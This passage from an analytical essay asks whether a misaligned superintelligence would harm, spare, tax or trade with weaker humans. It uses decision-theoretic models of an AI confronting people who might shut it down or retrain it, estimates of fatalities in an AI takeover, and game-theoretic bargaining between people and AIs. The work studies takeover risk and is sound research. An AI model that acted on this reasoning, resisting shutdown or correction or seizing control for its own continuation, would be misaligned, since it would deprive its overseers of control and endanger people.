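The argument also depends on the things people value competing for the same resources. That is plausible for land, energy and materials, but less so for friendship or music. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content, where the scarce resource is the user's attention. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. An even split gives 5 of each, or 20 in total. If the goal includes only two and the other two fall to zero, the total is about 14. Optimizing for any two of the four eventually made things worse than at the start.

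Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The AI could keep everything its goal omits at its present level, although this is hard when the goal omits many things and nobody knows what they are. People could also revise the goal at regular intervals as they see the results. On the island, they would tell the AI to start valuing farms once it had built 50 hectares of factories.

That second remedy requires people to have some power. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it works only if the AI doesn't change the world too fast for people to react and doesn't prevent them from adjusting its goal. But an AI that wants only factories would get fewer of them if people adjusted its goal, so it has a defensive motive to act against people, and a superintelligence could presumably stop them.

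### Harm to stop people from interfering

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) gives a formula for when an AI would gain by acting against people who might switch it off.

The AI receives a reward *r* in every time step in which it is running. In each step there is a probability *p* that people shut it down permanently. The AI can instead confront them and take control. That costs it *C*, along with the reward for that step, but afterwards it can run forever without risk. The discount factor, written *g* here, is the weight the AI puts on the next step relative to this one. The incentive to confront people is the value of taking control minus the value of carrying on under human oversight:

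incentive = −*C* + *gr*/(1 − *g*) − *r*/(1 − *g*(1 − *p*))

The middle term is the total value of running safely from the next step onwards. The last term is the total value of running until someone shuts the system down.

With *r* = 1 and *g* = 0.99, the middle term is 99. If *p* is 0.01, the last term is about 50, so the risk of shutdown halves the AI's expected future reward, and the AI would give up as much as about 49 to remove that risk. If *C* is 10, the incentive is about +38.7. If *p* falls to 0.001, the incentive is −2.0 and the AI does better by leaving people in charge. If people can't or won't shut it down, the incentive is −11, because there is no shutdown risk to remove.

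So the AI has no defensive reason to harm people who pose no danger to it. But until people reach that point, becoming weaker could increase the AI's incentive to harm them. Saklakov holds *C* fixed, but weaker people are presumably easier to overpower, which would lower *C*. The table shows how the incentive changes with both *C* and the danger people pose.

| | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0 |
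|---|---|---|---|
| ***C* = 10** | +38.7 | −2.0 | −11 |
| ***C* = 1** | +47.7 | +7.0 | −2 |
| ***C* = 0** | +48.7 | +8.0 | −1 |

An AI may still gain from removing a population that can do very little, if removing it takes almost no resources. If people become ten times less likely to shut the AI down and also ten times easier to defeat, the incentive to remove them drops from 38.7 to 7.0. It turns slightly negative, at about −0.1, only after another tenfold drop in both the likelihood of shutdown and the difficulty of defeating them.

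The calculation treats *p* as fixed, so in form it is single-agent optimization. But *p* depends on what people want. If they no longer wanted to switch the AI off, *p* would be zero and the AI would have no reason to confront them. People are strategic players wherever changing only their payoffs would reverse the sign of the AI's incentive. Game theory therefore applies to defensive harm in a way that it doesn't apply to incidental harm.

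Saklakov also models the human side. If people know that the AI wouldn't lose by attacking, they have a reason to shut it down first, so no peaceful equilibrium exists. This reasoning applies to an AI that people can still shut down. Under extreme asymmetry, they might fear the AI just as much but be unable to shut it down.

The formula also assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which overstates the incentive for an AI that might lose. It understates the incentive in another way, because it keeps the reward per step the same before and after a takeover and so leaves out anything the AI might gain besides safety. Suppose that control of people's land and power stations would raise the reward by 12%. With *C* = 10 and *p* = 0, the incentive becomes −10 + 99 × 1.12 − 100, or about +0.9. The AI now gains by confronting people who would never have acted against it. That extra 12% is the motive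 in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, and people can't remove it by becoming weaker.

A superintelligence might still have a defensive motive to harm people who can do nothing to it. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that a civilization that has built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival. He thinks getting rid of people would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent this.

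Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagrees in a comment on the post. He writes that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to well below one in a billion. Another commenter adds that providing several superintelligent police officers for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the humans alive.

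Christiano thinks it is more plausible that a weak AI would kill people for its own safety, because it may have no other way to secure itself. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger share of people while taking over, because they would find it harder to ensure success otherwise. If Christiano and Greenblatt are right, defensive harm is most likely when people are weak enough to defeat but still strong enough to pose a threat. A superintelligence far beyond that point could guard people or kill them with very little effort, and its choice would depend on whether it had any reason to keep them alive.

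### The price of sparing people

An agent that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Earth has a radius of about 6,370 kilometres and lies about 150 million kilometres from the Sun. The share of sunlight that falls on it is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, or (6,370 / 150,000,000)² / 4.

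Some people find this reassuring. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that the same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77, and that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would hardly notice the loss. Arnault could give you the money, as could someone much poorer, but he doesn't want to, and a larger fortune wouldn't make him want to.

Soares makes the same argument about energy on Earth. An agent can use both the Sun and the biosphere, so it has reason to harvest the biosphere if that yields more energy than it takes, regardless of the Sun's size. The agent might also kill everyone without harvesting the biosphere, since Earth would freeze if it blocked or dismantled the Sun.

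This reasoning is sound for an agent with no concern for people at all. If sparing them sets back its goals even slightly and brings it no benefit, its best action is not to spare them. But an advantage of a few parts in ten billion is so small that, as the influence-and-margin bound implies, even a tiny human influence might change the choice. A tiny preference of the agent's own for sparing people might also be enough.

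Christiano's main objection is that even very slight preferences about people would matter more to an AI than the resources it could gain by killing them. He guesses that this gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on causes that matter little to most of them, such as preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. However, a slight preference could also lead an AI to kill people, if it preferred that they not exist.

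Christiano and Greenblatt both think an AI that kept humans alive would lose more from delay than from giving up sunlight. If it built factories and power plants as fast as it could, it would soon make Earth uninhabitable, so it would have to build a little more slowly or carefully. Greenblatt estimates the delay at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use. If those resources shrank evenly to nothing over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose about one part in 120 billion.

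Greenblatt describes three ways in which slight concern could still fail to protect people, including impatience and competition. An impatient AI that valued everything 1% less for each month it had to wait would lose 1% of that value through a month's delay, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. If several AIs were racing for resources, one of them might lose a large part of its final share through a short delay. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. People would then be victims of a game in which they weren't players, because the AIs would be destroying their habitat to beat one another.

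The third is neglect. An AI might have a slight wish to keep people alive but never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations rarely pursue very small priorities well when these are unrelated to the rest of their work, though he thinks an AI engaged in a vast industrial expansion might do better.

He also estimates probabilities, assuming that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because some other agent would reward them for it. He gives about a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that it exists and suffices. Allowing for stronger motives as well, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity and a 15% chance that it kills everyone.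 After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want people dead, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction, with about half of all people dying on average. These figures are guesses, and he calls the topic very speculative.

Whether an AI's slight concern for people would protect them may depend on whether that concern grows with the AI's resources. Suppose an AI could eventually reach ten billion galaxies, and sparing people would mean giving up a billionth of them. An AI willing to give up a billionth of whatever it has would spare them. An AI that valued their survival only as much as one extra star would not, because a billionth of the total is ten galaxies. The second AI might have treated people well while it was confined to the solar system and had little to lose by waiting. As its prospects grew, it would lose more by delaying, while its concern for people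 stayed the same.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepts his reasoning but puts the chance that training would give an AI the right sort of concern for people at about 1%. The commenter argues that this concern would survive the AI's growth into a superintelligence only if alignment work had been very successful, and that work that successful would probably have prevented the takeover.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI's slight concern for people would take a form they would like. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, they suppose for the sake of argument that an AI devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". They expect its other preferences to distort this one. Conservationists want to preserve nature, but given the power, many would edit out the parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI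 might likewise preserve people but edit them to suit its taste. It might also decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise mostly for them, since they are the most numerous animals.

Even in Greenblatt's more hopeful outcomes, people could lose nearly everything they now depend on. He points out that an AI with only a very slight motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and house people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, because either would take fewer resources than preserving Earth.

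The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Greenblatt accepts that if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die. Soares, in his replies to Christiano, calls it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He also says he can't rule out with high confidence that humanity would get a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. They mainly disagree about whether an AI's goals would include real people in a way those people would find acceptable. Premise 4 assumes that they wouldn't, and we can't determine from the size of the power gap whether that assumption is true.

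### Roads that went around the ants

Real road builders have sometimes gone to great trouble over ants. The A470, the main road between north and south Wales, was subsiding near Machynlleth, beside the second-largest colony of red wood ants in Wales. The Independent's *End of the road for ants that caused motoring headache* reports that temporary traffic lights had reduced half a mile of the road to a single carriageway for six years. The ants' fate was "a major consideration" in planning the repairs, and the county council consulted an invertebrate ecologist on how to do the least damage.

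When engineers widened the A9 in Scotland, workers dug up wood ant nests, moved them in hessian sacks to a new site and left food there to encourage the ants to stay. The Press and Journal's *Ants nests moved to make way for dualled A9* reports that earlier schemes of this kind "have not prospered". Cairngorms National Park Authority's *Wood Ant Translocation Guidance* (2022) has separate instructions for nests under direct threat of destruction. Germany's national railway, Deutsche Bahn, says in *We protect even the smallest creatures* that it moves the anthills of one endangered species whenever it finds them during construction. It moved two from the site of a Berlin station and spread a circle of sugar around each to feed the ants while they settled in.

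These ants had no more influence than the ones in Musk's story, and the builders were making a single-agent choice, as premise 3 says. But somebody with a say in the matter cared about ants. That was enough to change the plans, even though British law doesn't protect wood ants (Rewilding Britain, *Wood ant*).

Such cases are probably exceptional. Newspapers report on road builders who make allowances for ants because most don't, and the species in these stories are rare and have human admirers. No one would bring in an ecologist for a colony of common garden ants under the same road. We also can't infer from these cases how likely an AI is to care about people, since the concern came from humans with a long tradition of nature conservation.

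The A470 case shows that an agent can care about a group's survival and still accept heavy losses among its members. The conservation agency wanted the colony to survive, but it accepted a route that would destroy 12 of the 29 nests. A superintelligence that cared about humanity's survival in the same way might regard the loss of two people in every five as a success.

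## Being useful to a stronger agent

The wood ants beside the A470 were protected because somebody cared about them, but being useful can also protect a weaker creature. A beekeeper who felt nothing for his bees would still feed them through the winter to get next year's honey. A superintelligence that gave no weight to people's interests might likewise keep them alive for what they produced.

The possibility that people stay useful to a high-power system bears on premise 1. Salib and Goldstein doubt that such a system would compete strategically with people, partly because it may need nothing from them. If people stayed useful, the system could lose something by starting a fight even if it were certain to win.

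### Why people don't trade with ants

People who expect a superintelligence to disregard humanity often remark that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) mostly disagrees with the usual explanation, which is that ants have nothing we want that we couldn't simply take. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, check whether a foundation is rotting, or dig a tunnel for a new pipe so that nobody had to dig up the garden. Farmers have used them against other insects since about 400 AD. We could get almost none of these services by force, because we can kill ants and take back our crumbs but can't threaten them into working.

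Grace also estimates that an ant colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5 a day, while human cleaners in the United States charge around $35 an hour. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar, so she supposes that a colony would work for $5. Based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she estimates that a colony can carry about 70 grams a day, and the crumbs on the cafeteria floor might weigh 50 grams.

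In her view, we can't make the deal because we can't communicate with ants. We can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return, and they may not remember a bargain they made five minutes ago. An AI could talk to people, so it wouldn't face this obstacle. Very little communication might be enough. If we could tell ants that leaving the kitchen would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain, and the ants would only need to be able to walk.

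People could not expect much payment for getting out of the way, though. If a superintelligence could remove them from a site at a cost of 3, it would pay them at most 3 to leave, and removing them would cost less as it became more powerful. They would also need somewhere to go that it didn't want.

Grace's critics replied that people can communicate with some animals and still don't trade with them in any ordinary sense. Being able to communicate makes someone more useful without giving them the power to refuse. A sheepdog understands commands and rewards, but its owner decides what it gets, and people spent thousands of years breeding wolves into cooperative dogs. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved, but that didn't lead them to offer wages.

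Critics also pointed out that trade requires the weaker side to be the cheapest way of getting the work done. If a small robot could clean pipes for less than the price of the sugar, or if a laboratory could breed ants that ate half as much, people would still have no reason to employ the ants that could talk. Grace partly concedes this, since ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI will probably be able to do everything people do at some point. She doubts only that this will happen as soon as AIs become very powerful, but under extreme asymmetry we have to assume that it has happened.

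### Comparative advantage

Someone who is worse at every task can still be worth hiring. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills her clients $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant who would charge $300 to prepare Alice's tax return. Betty would need an hour, and Alice could do it in half an hour. But half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. Alice has the *absolute advantage* at tax returns because she is faster, but Betty has the *comparative advantage* because she gives up less by doing one.

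The same arithmetic could apply to a superintelligence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it and people can both write computer programs and repair servers.

| Output in one hour | Programs | or repairs |
|---|---|---|
| **A machine run by the superintelligence** | 100 | 20 |
| **A person** | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a person can write 1 program or make 2 repairs in an hour, while a superintelligence can write 100 programs or make 20 repairs. The superintelligence could write 5 programs in the time it takes to make one repair, whereas a person could write only half a program in the time they take. Both sides therefore gain if the superintelligence trades one program for each repair. The person gets 2 programs for an hour's work instead of 1, and the superintelligence gives up 1 program per repair instead of 5. In a ten-hour day, the person makes 20 repairs, which would have taken the superintelligence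 an hour.

The argument from comparative advantage compares trading with people to leaving them alone, but a superintelligence would have other options. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that the theory predicts mutual gains only under certain conditions, and that an agent doesn't have to pay people if it can force them to work or take their resources.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* shows how much more a stronger agent can gain by taking than by trading. A person can make either a hamburger or a cat video with 10,000 joules of energy. An AI can make a hamburger with 5 joules and a cat video with 20. If the person swaps a video for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used to make one. Taking that energy is worth a thousand times as much to the AI as the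 trade. If the AI lost only the trade when an attempt failed, it would gain on average by trying whenever its chance of success was above about 1 in 1,000.

### What a worker costs

To find where trade stops benefiting the superintelligence, we can count the resources that the server example left out. The person's food, water and heating use energy and materials that could run a machine for 0.4 hours a day. Explaining the work, checking it and correcting mistakes takes 0.2 hours of machine time. The person's home stands on land where solar panels could power a machine for another 0.2 hours. The person therefore uses 0.8 machine hours a day and saves 1, so the superintelligence gains 0.2 by keeping them.

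A gain that small could be wiped out if just one worker in a hundred sabotaged 20 machine hours' worth of work a day. That is an average loss of 0.2 machine hours per worker per day, which would leave the superintelligence only breaking even.

Faster machines would have the same effect. At 25 repairs an hour instead of 20, a machine does the person's daily work in 0.8 hours, and supporting the person uses resources worth exactly that much machine time. At 40 repairs an hour, the person saves half an hour of machine time but still uses resources worth 0.8 hours, so the superintelligence does better by putting the person's food, energy and land to other uses. The person keeps the comparative advantage in repairs throughout, because even at 40 an hour the machine gives up 2.5 programs for each repair, five times as many as the person does.

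A superintelligence that is going to keep people can use comparative advantage to decide which jobs to give them. To decide whether to keep them, it has to determine whether they do the work using less of its scarce resources than the alternatives would.

In a discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one participant argues that if AIs are perfect substitutes for people and need fewer physical resources, people have a comparative advantage "only in theory", and it makes more sense to use the resources that would support people to run more AIs. Another replies that perfect substitution is "a very big if", because outperforming people at a narrowly defined job is not enough, and mentions chess engines. People still pay to watch human chess players, although engines are stronger and cheaper. But that demand comes from other people, and a misaligned superintelligence might not share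 it.

### When the scarce resource is one people don't need

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade breaks down if an AI is short of energy. People need energy too, and an AI that used it more efficiently would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

They hope the AI will be short of something else. They imagine one whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It is better than people at every job involved, including looking after its own hardware, but it never has enough computing power because there are always more primes to find. While its chips are controlling a repair robot, they can't look for primes. People don't need advanced chips to live, so the AI does better to hire them for the repairs in exchange for things it can easily provide, such as energy or the formula for a vaccine.

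In the server example, the superintelligence would then lose almost nothing by letting people use energy and land. Only the 0.2 hours of supervision would matter, and trade would be worthwhile until a machine could do 100 repairs an hour. If supervision got faster along with everything else, trade could remain worthwhile indefinitely. According to Salib and Goldstein, this requires that the AI remain short of some resource that people's work uses little of, and that it always have something valuable to do with one more unit of that resource. Neither condition limits how intelligent the AI can be.

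The first condition is hard to sustain. An AI that is short of chips and has energy to spare has a reason to build chip factories, which use energy, land and materials. It would keep building them until another unit of energy was worth as much in running chips as in making them. It would then be short of both chips and energy, so any energy people used would reduce how much computing it could do. Trade would last only if something stopped a superintelligence from turning the resources people need into the ones it lacks.

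Machines also keep getting cheaper to run. On five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, according to a September 2026 report summarized in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Repairing servers is a different kind of work and may not follow this trend. If it did, work that saved an hour of machine time this year would save less than five minutes next year.

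Salib and Goldstein give other reasons why people could stay useful for a while. Training data for some tasks may be hard to get, robots may remain clumsier than people, and AIs that learned from human writing might prefer people to do certain jobs. The first two would delay the point at which AIs are better at everything. The third would be a preference about people, like the slight concern that Christiano and Greenblatt discuss, and it could protect people even if their work wasn't worth the expense.

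### Wages without a floor

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models wages when AI can do every job, given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. Nobody will pay a worker more than it would cost to have computers do the same work, so that cost caps wages. Wages stay above zero because computing power spent on a person's job can't be used for anything else. On average, they end up higher than before such AI existed. But the cap stays fixed while the economy grows, so workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero.

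Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy's computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

In the model, AIs also move into all the tasks that growth depends on, rather than leaving some entirely to people as comparative advantage might suggest. If AIs did half of these tasks and people did the rest, the AIs' output would grow with computing power while people's would not, and the economy would soon have far too much of one and too little of the other. People could work alongside AIs on these tasks or do things that growth doesn't depend on, for which Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

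Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's model as a formal version of the argument that an AI would find something worth exchanging even with creatures who were like ants to it. The model assumes that the weaker side is safe, since no one in it can take what workers own. It also assumes a competitive market that pays everyone what their work adds. This implies that wages would be positive, but the model leaves out workers' upkeep, so it doesn't show that anyone could live on those wages.

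*On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the point more generally. Comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not what anyone gets paid. Billions of people could each have a job at which they were relatively least bad and still earn too little to buy food. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. It adds that people might still live well on dividends, government support or charity. Those depend on somebody respecting people's property or caring what happens to them, rather than on people being useful.

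### Theft, taxes and payment in advance

The economist Henry Thompson argues that people could survive under a superintelligence that did not respect their property or welfare. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the superintelligence wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which people produce. Thompson starts with people who can defend themselves and removes their defences one at a time. The numbers below are made up to fit the rankings in the models.

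At first people can still punish theft. Stealing zinc is worth 10 to the superintelligence if it goes unpunished, buying it is worth 4, and stealing it is worth −5 if people respond with a punishment such as capping its electricity. The superintelligence moves first. People lose 8 if they accept the theft. If they would lose only 3 by recovering the zinc and punishing the superintelligence, they will punish it, and a superintelligence that foresees this will buy. If they would lose 9 by punishing it, they will accept the theft, and it will steal. People are strategic players here because changing only their loss from punishing changes what the superintelligence does.

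Next, the superintelligence becomes too strong to punish, but it has rivals. As described earlier, people then tolerate skimming but flee from outright theft. Their threat to flee works only if the superintelligence cares enough about the future and a rival would take less from them. Thompson suggests that a rival might want less zinc or be more benevolent. If the rivals collude, or one of them grows far stronger than the rest, people have nowhere to go.

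The remaining case is a monopolist. It can steal everything at once, which brings in *S* = 10, but people then produce so little that stealing brings in only *s* = 1 in each later period. Or it can tax them, taking *T* = 6 every period and leaving them enough to make further production worthwhile. It could also trade with them, but that is always worse for it than taxing because it would have to pay.

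The choice depends on the superintelligence's discount factor, *δ*, which is higher the more patient it is. Taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), and stealing is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). Taxing is at least as good when

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The left side is the future income that stealing destroys, and the right side is the extra income from stealing today. With these numbers, the superintelligence taxes people if *δ* is at least 4/9. At *δ* = 0.9, taxing is worth 60 and stealing 19. At *δ* = 0.3, taxing is worth about 8.6 and stealing about 10.4.

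Thompson writes that in this case "humans have no choices." The superintelligence compares three streams of income and takes the largest, much as the owner of a wood might compare felling every tree now with cutting a few each year. This is single-agent optimization, and people survive it even though the agent doesn't care about them. Premise 3 can therefore be true while premise 4 is false, even without the concern for others that saved the wood ants.

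People's wishes may still matter, depending on why the income from theft falls from 10 to 1. Thompson's main explanation is that people who have lost everything see little point in producing more. Suppose they loved making zinc and would keep making it even after losing everything. The superintelligence could then take 10 in every period, and stealing would beat taxing at any discount factor. Changing only what people want would have changed its best action, so by the earlier test they are strategic players, even though the model gives them no decision to make. Thompson also mentions that theft might destroy people's capacity to produce. In that case they are like the wood, and the superintelligence would have reason to preserve that capacity whatever people wanted.

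Survival on these terms might not be pleasant. Thompson says that the same reasoning applies to slavery, and that a superintelligence would give the people it owned food, health care and education to the extent that this raised their output, and would avoid torture because it lowers output. It might also commit to a fixed tax, as some rulers have done, so that people would invest more and it could collect more.

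The last case also limits the superintelligence to one opportunity to take anything, perhaps because many others have claims on the same zinc. Thompson adapts this model from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People move first and decide whether to produce a large surplus or only enough for themselves. If there is a surplus, the superintelligence steals it and gets 10. If there isn't, it gets 1 from stealing and 2 from ignoring people and doing something else. It can also pay people now for zinc that they will make later. The zinc is worth 4 to it on delivery, so with a discount factor of *β* for the delay, paying in advance is worth 4*β*, which is better than ignoring people whenever *β* is above one half.

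People wouldn't have to organize a strike to make this work. Anyone who produced a surplus would expect to lose it, so each person has a reason to produce only what they need. It is less certain that people would keep the bargain once they had been paid. In the model, those who take the payment and make nothing lose the little they have left, and Thompson concludes that they would always deliver. But the model leaves out the effort they save by not working. If making the zinc took more effort than their few remaining possessions were worth to them, they would do better to break the promise, and a superintelligence that foresaw this wouldn't pay.

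Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can neither punish the superintelligence nor leave, and it is too impatient to value what they would produce later. Proposals to make AIs safer by having them care only about the near future might therefore backfire, because an impatient superintelligence would steal from people.

He also considers an agent that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. People could pay it to stop. Worse harm would give them more reason to pay, but it wouldn't make what they have more valuable to the agent. If polluting saves the agent 100 and everything people could offer is worth 5 to it, it will keep polluting however desperate they are.

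### Replacing people

Thompson's monopolist can trade with people, tax them or steal from them. His models don't let it clear them away and use their land and energy for machines that mine zinc, but we can add this option to the monopolist case with one more line of algebra.

Suppose the superintelligence can replace people at a one-off cost *K*, which covers removing them and building the machines. From then on, the same land and energy bring in *R* per period, counting from the current one. Replacing people is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) − *K*, and taxing them is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* shows that replacement is better when

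*R* − *T* > *K*(1 − *δ*)

The left side is how much more the machines bring in each period. The right side is the cost of replacement spread over all future periods, which becomes very small when *δ* is close to 1.

If *K* is 20 and *R* is 7, with the other numbers as before, the machines are only slightly more productive than the people they replace and cost more than three periods of tax income. The condition becomes 1 > 20(1 − *δ*), so replacement is better than taxing when *δ* is above 0.95.

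| Discount factor | Steal | Tax | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.4 | 8.6 | −10 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 109 | 600 | 680 |

People are now safe only if the superintelligence is moderately patient. It robs them if its discount factor *δ* is below 4/9 and replaces them if *δ* is above 0.95. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because software can have backups and no natural lifespan. In his model this patience protects people, but here it also makes the superintelligence willing to accept a large one-time loss for a small permanent improvement. If a period is a year, a discount factor of 0.95 means valuing next year's income 5% less than this year's, and an agent with plans for other galaxies would presumably discount less.

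If *R* is less than *T*, replacement is never worthwhile, however patient the superintelligence is. Thompson gives a reason why *R* might be that low. Processing power that runs a mine can't also do interstellar engineering, he says, so the machines do better to leave zinc mining to people. In the extended model this would lower *R*, because *R* has to account for whatever else the machines could have done. Whether it would lower *R* enough depends, as in the example of the servers, on whether people use fewer scarce resources than machines for the same output. Better technology would tend to raise *R* and reduce *K*. At *δ* = 0.9, for instance, the superintelligence prefers to tax people when *K* is 20, but would replace them if *K* fell below 10. The superintelligence could also raise *T* by educating people and giving them better tools, though human bodies and the length of a working day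 limit how far *T* could rise.

A superintelligence that was unsure about *R* might have a reason to wait. It could switch from taxing people to using machines at any time, but it might not be able to bring people back if the machines produced less than expected. Waiting would protect people for as long as the superintelligence expected to learn something from it.

The comparison may also come out differently for different people. Each of the first million people repairing servers would probably save more machine time than the eight billionth, who might find nothing left to repair. A superintelligence that kept people only for their work would keep only as many as were worth their upkeep. Similarly, horses can still pull carts as well as they ever could, but engines now do it for less. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, the world has about 40% fewer horses than in 1890 and Europe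 about 90% fewer, and people keep the remaining horses largely for entertainment.

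## Bargaining before the gap opens

People can still influence how powerful AI becomes, whereas horses had no say in whether anyone built engines. If people expect to lose that influence, they have to decide how to use it while they have it. Until they lose it, a conflict with AI is still fully a strategic game, because either side could lose.

Salib and Goldstein's moderate-power AIs belong to this period.

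### A prisoner's dilemma between people and AIs

Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. Salib and Goldstein argue that if the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. An AI can't achieve its goals once the company has shut it down or retrained it, so it has a reason to resist. If it resists, the state will side with the company. The company has too little reason to be careful, because it gets the whole benefit of a shutdown while everyone shares the danger of retaliation.

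Their model treats humanity as one player and AIs as the other. People can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI can attack by permanently stopping people from pursuing their goals. Each side has a reason to make its attack decisive, because a partial attack would leave the other able to retaliate. In each cell, people's payoff is listed first.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
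|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If it doesn't, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore their dominant action. It is also the AI's, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if both held back.

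The payoffs are only illustrative, but their ranking matters. If a surprise attack destroyed so much that the attacker's payoff was only 2,500, each side would do better to leave the other alone, provided it expected the same in return. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't help, they argue, because it already expects people to shut it down, and no court could do anything worse to it. A right not to be deleted or retrained might do better. Suppose people still made the AI work for them but treated it well enough that its payoff was 1,500 and theirs was 3,500. Both would prefer this arrangement, because the AI could get only 1,000 by fighting and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

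This peace is fragile, though. The AI needs more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If the payoff from a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division would satisfy both sides. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because everything it gave the AI would come out of their own share.

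### Trade as a reason not to fight

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, since after a successful attack there might be no court left and nobody to bring the case. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as a supply of computing power in exchange for a new vaccine. Each side would otherwise be tempted to take the other's goods without paying, but enforcement makes both better off keeping the bargain.

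In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends trade for good. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking at the start.

That total does not discount later gains, which agents usually value less. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed, but it also limits the total. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), where *δ* is the discount factor from one trade to the next. This exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. If the two sides traded once a year, they would have to value next year's gains at more than 99.94% of this year's, but if they traded every day, about 80% would be enough.

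Even with patient players, peace isn't guaranteed. Mutual attack remains a Nash equilibrium, because if one side attacks, the other gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by trying to trade. Salib and Goldstein point out that the game is now a *stag hunt*, in which cooperating is best only if the other side cooperates too. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to attack. If trade is worth 20,000, that threshold rises to about 94%. Salib and Goldstein think that granting legal rights would help here even if it left the payoffs unchanged, because it would show AIs that people intended to trade.

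### What each side could get by fighting

The prisoner's dilemma offers only two actions, attacking or holding back. Real opponents can also divide what they are fighting over, and the political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they ever fail to do so. In his example, two people can agree on any split of $100, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each of them, so both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30.

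The same reasoning works for people and an AI. Let everything at stake be worth 1, let *p* be the probability that the AI would win a war, and let *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴴ be what the war would cost the AI and humanity. By fighting, the AI expects *p* − *c*ᴬ, so it won't accept less. People expect 1 − *p* − *c*ᴴ, and they won't accept less than that either. The share that people receive in a peaceful deal must therefore lie between

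1 − *p* − *c*ᴴ and 1 − *p* + *c*ᴬ

The width of this range is *c*ᴬ + *c*ᴴ, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. The next table keeps the cost to humanity at 0.1 and makes the AI stronger. It shows zero where the lower end would be negative, because people can't receive less than nothing.

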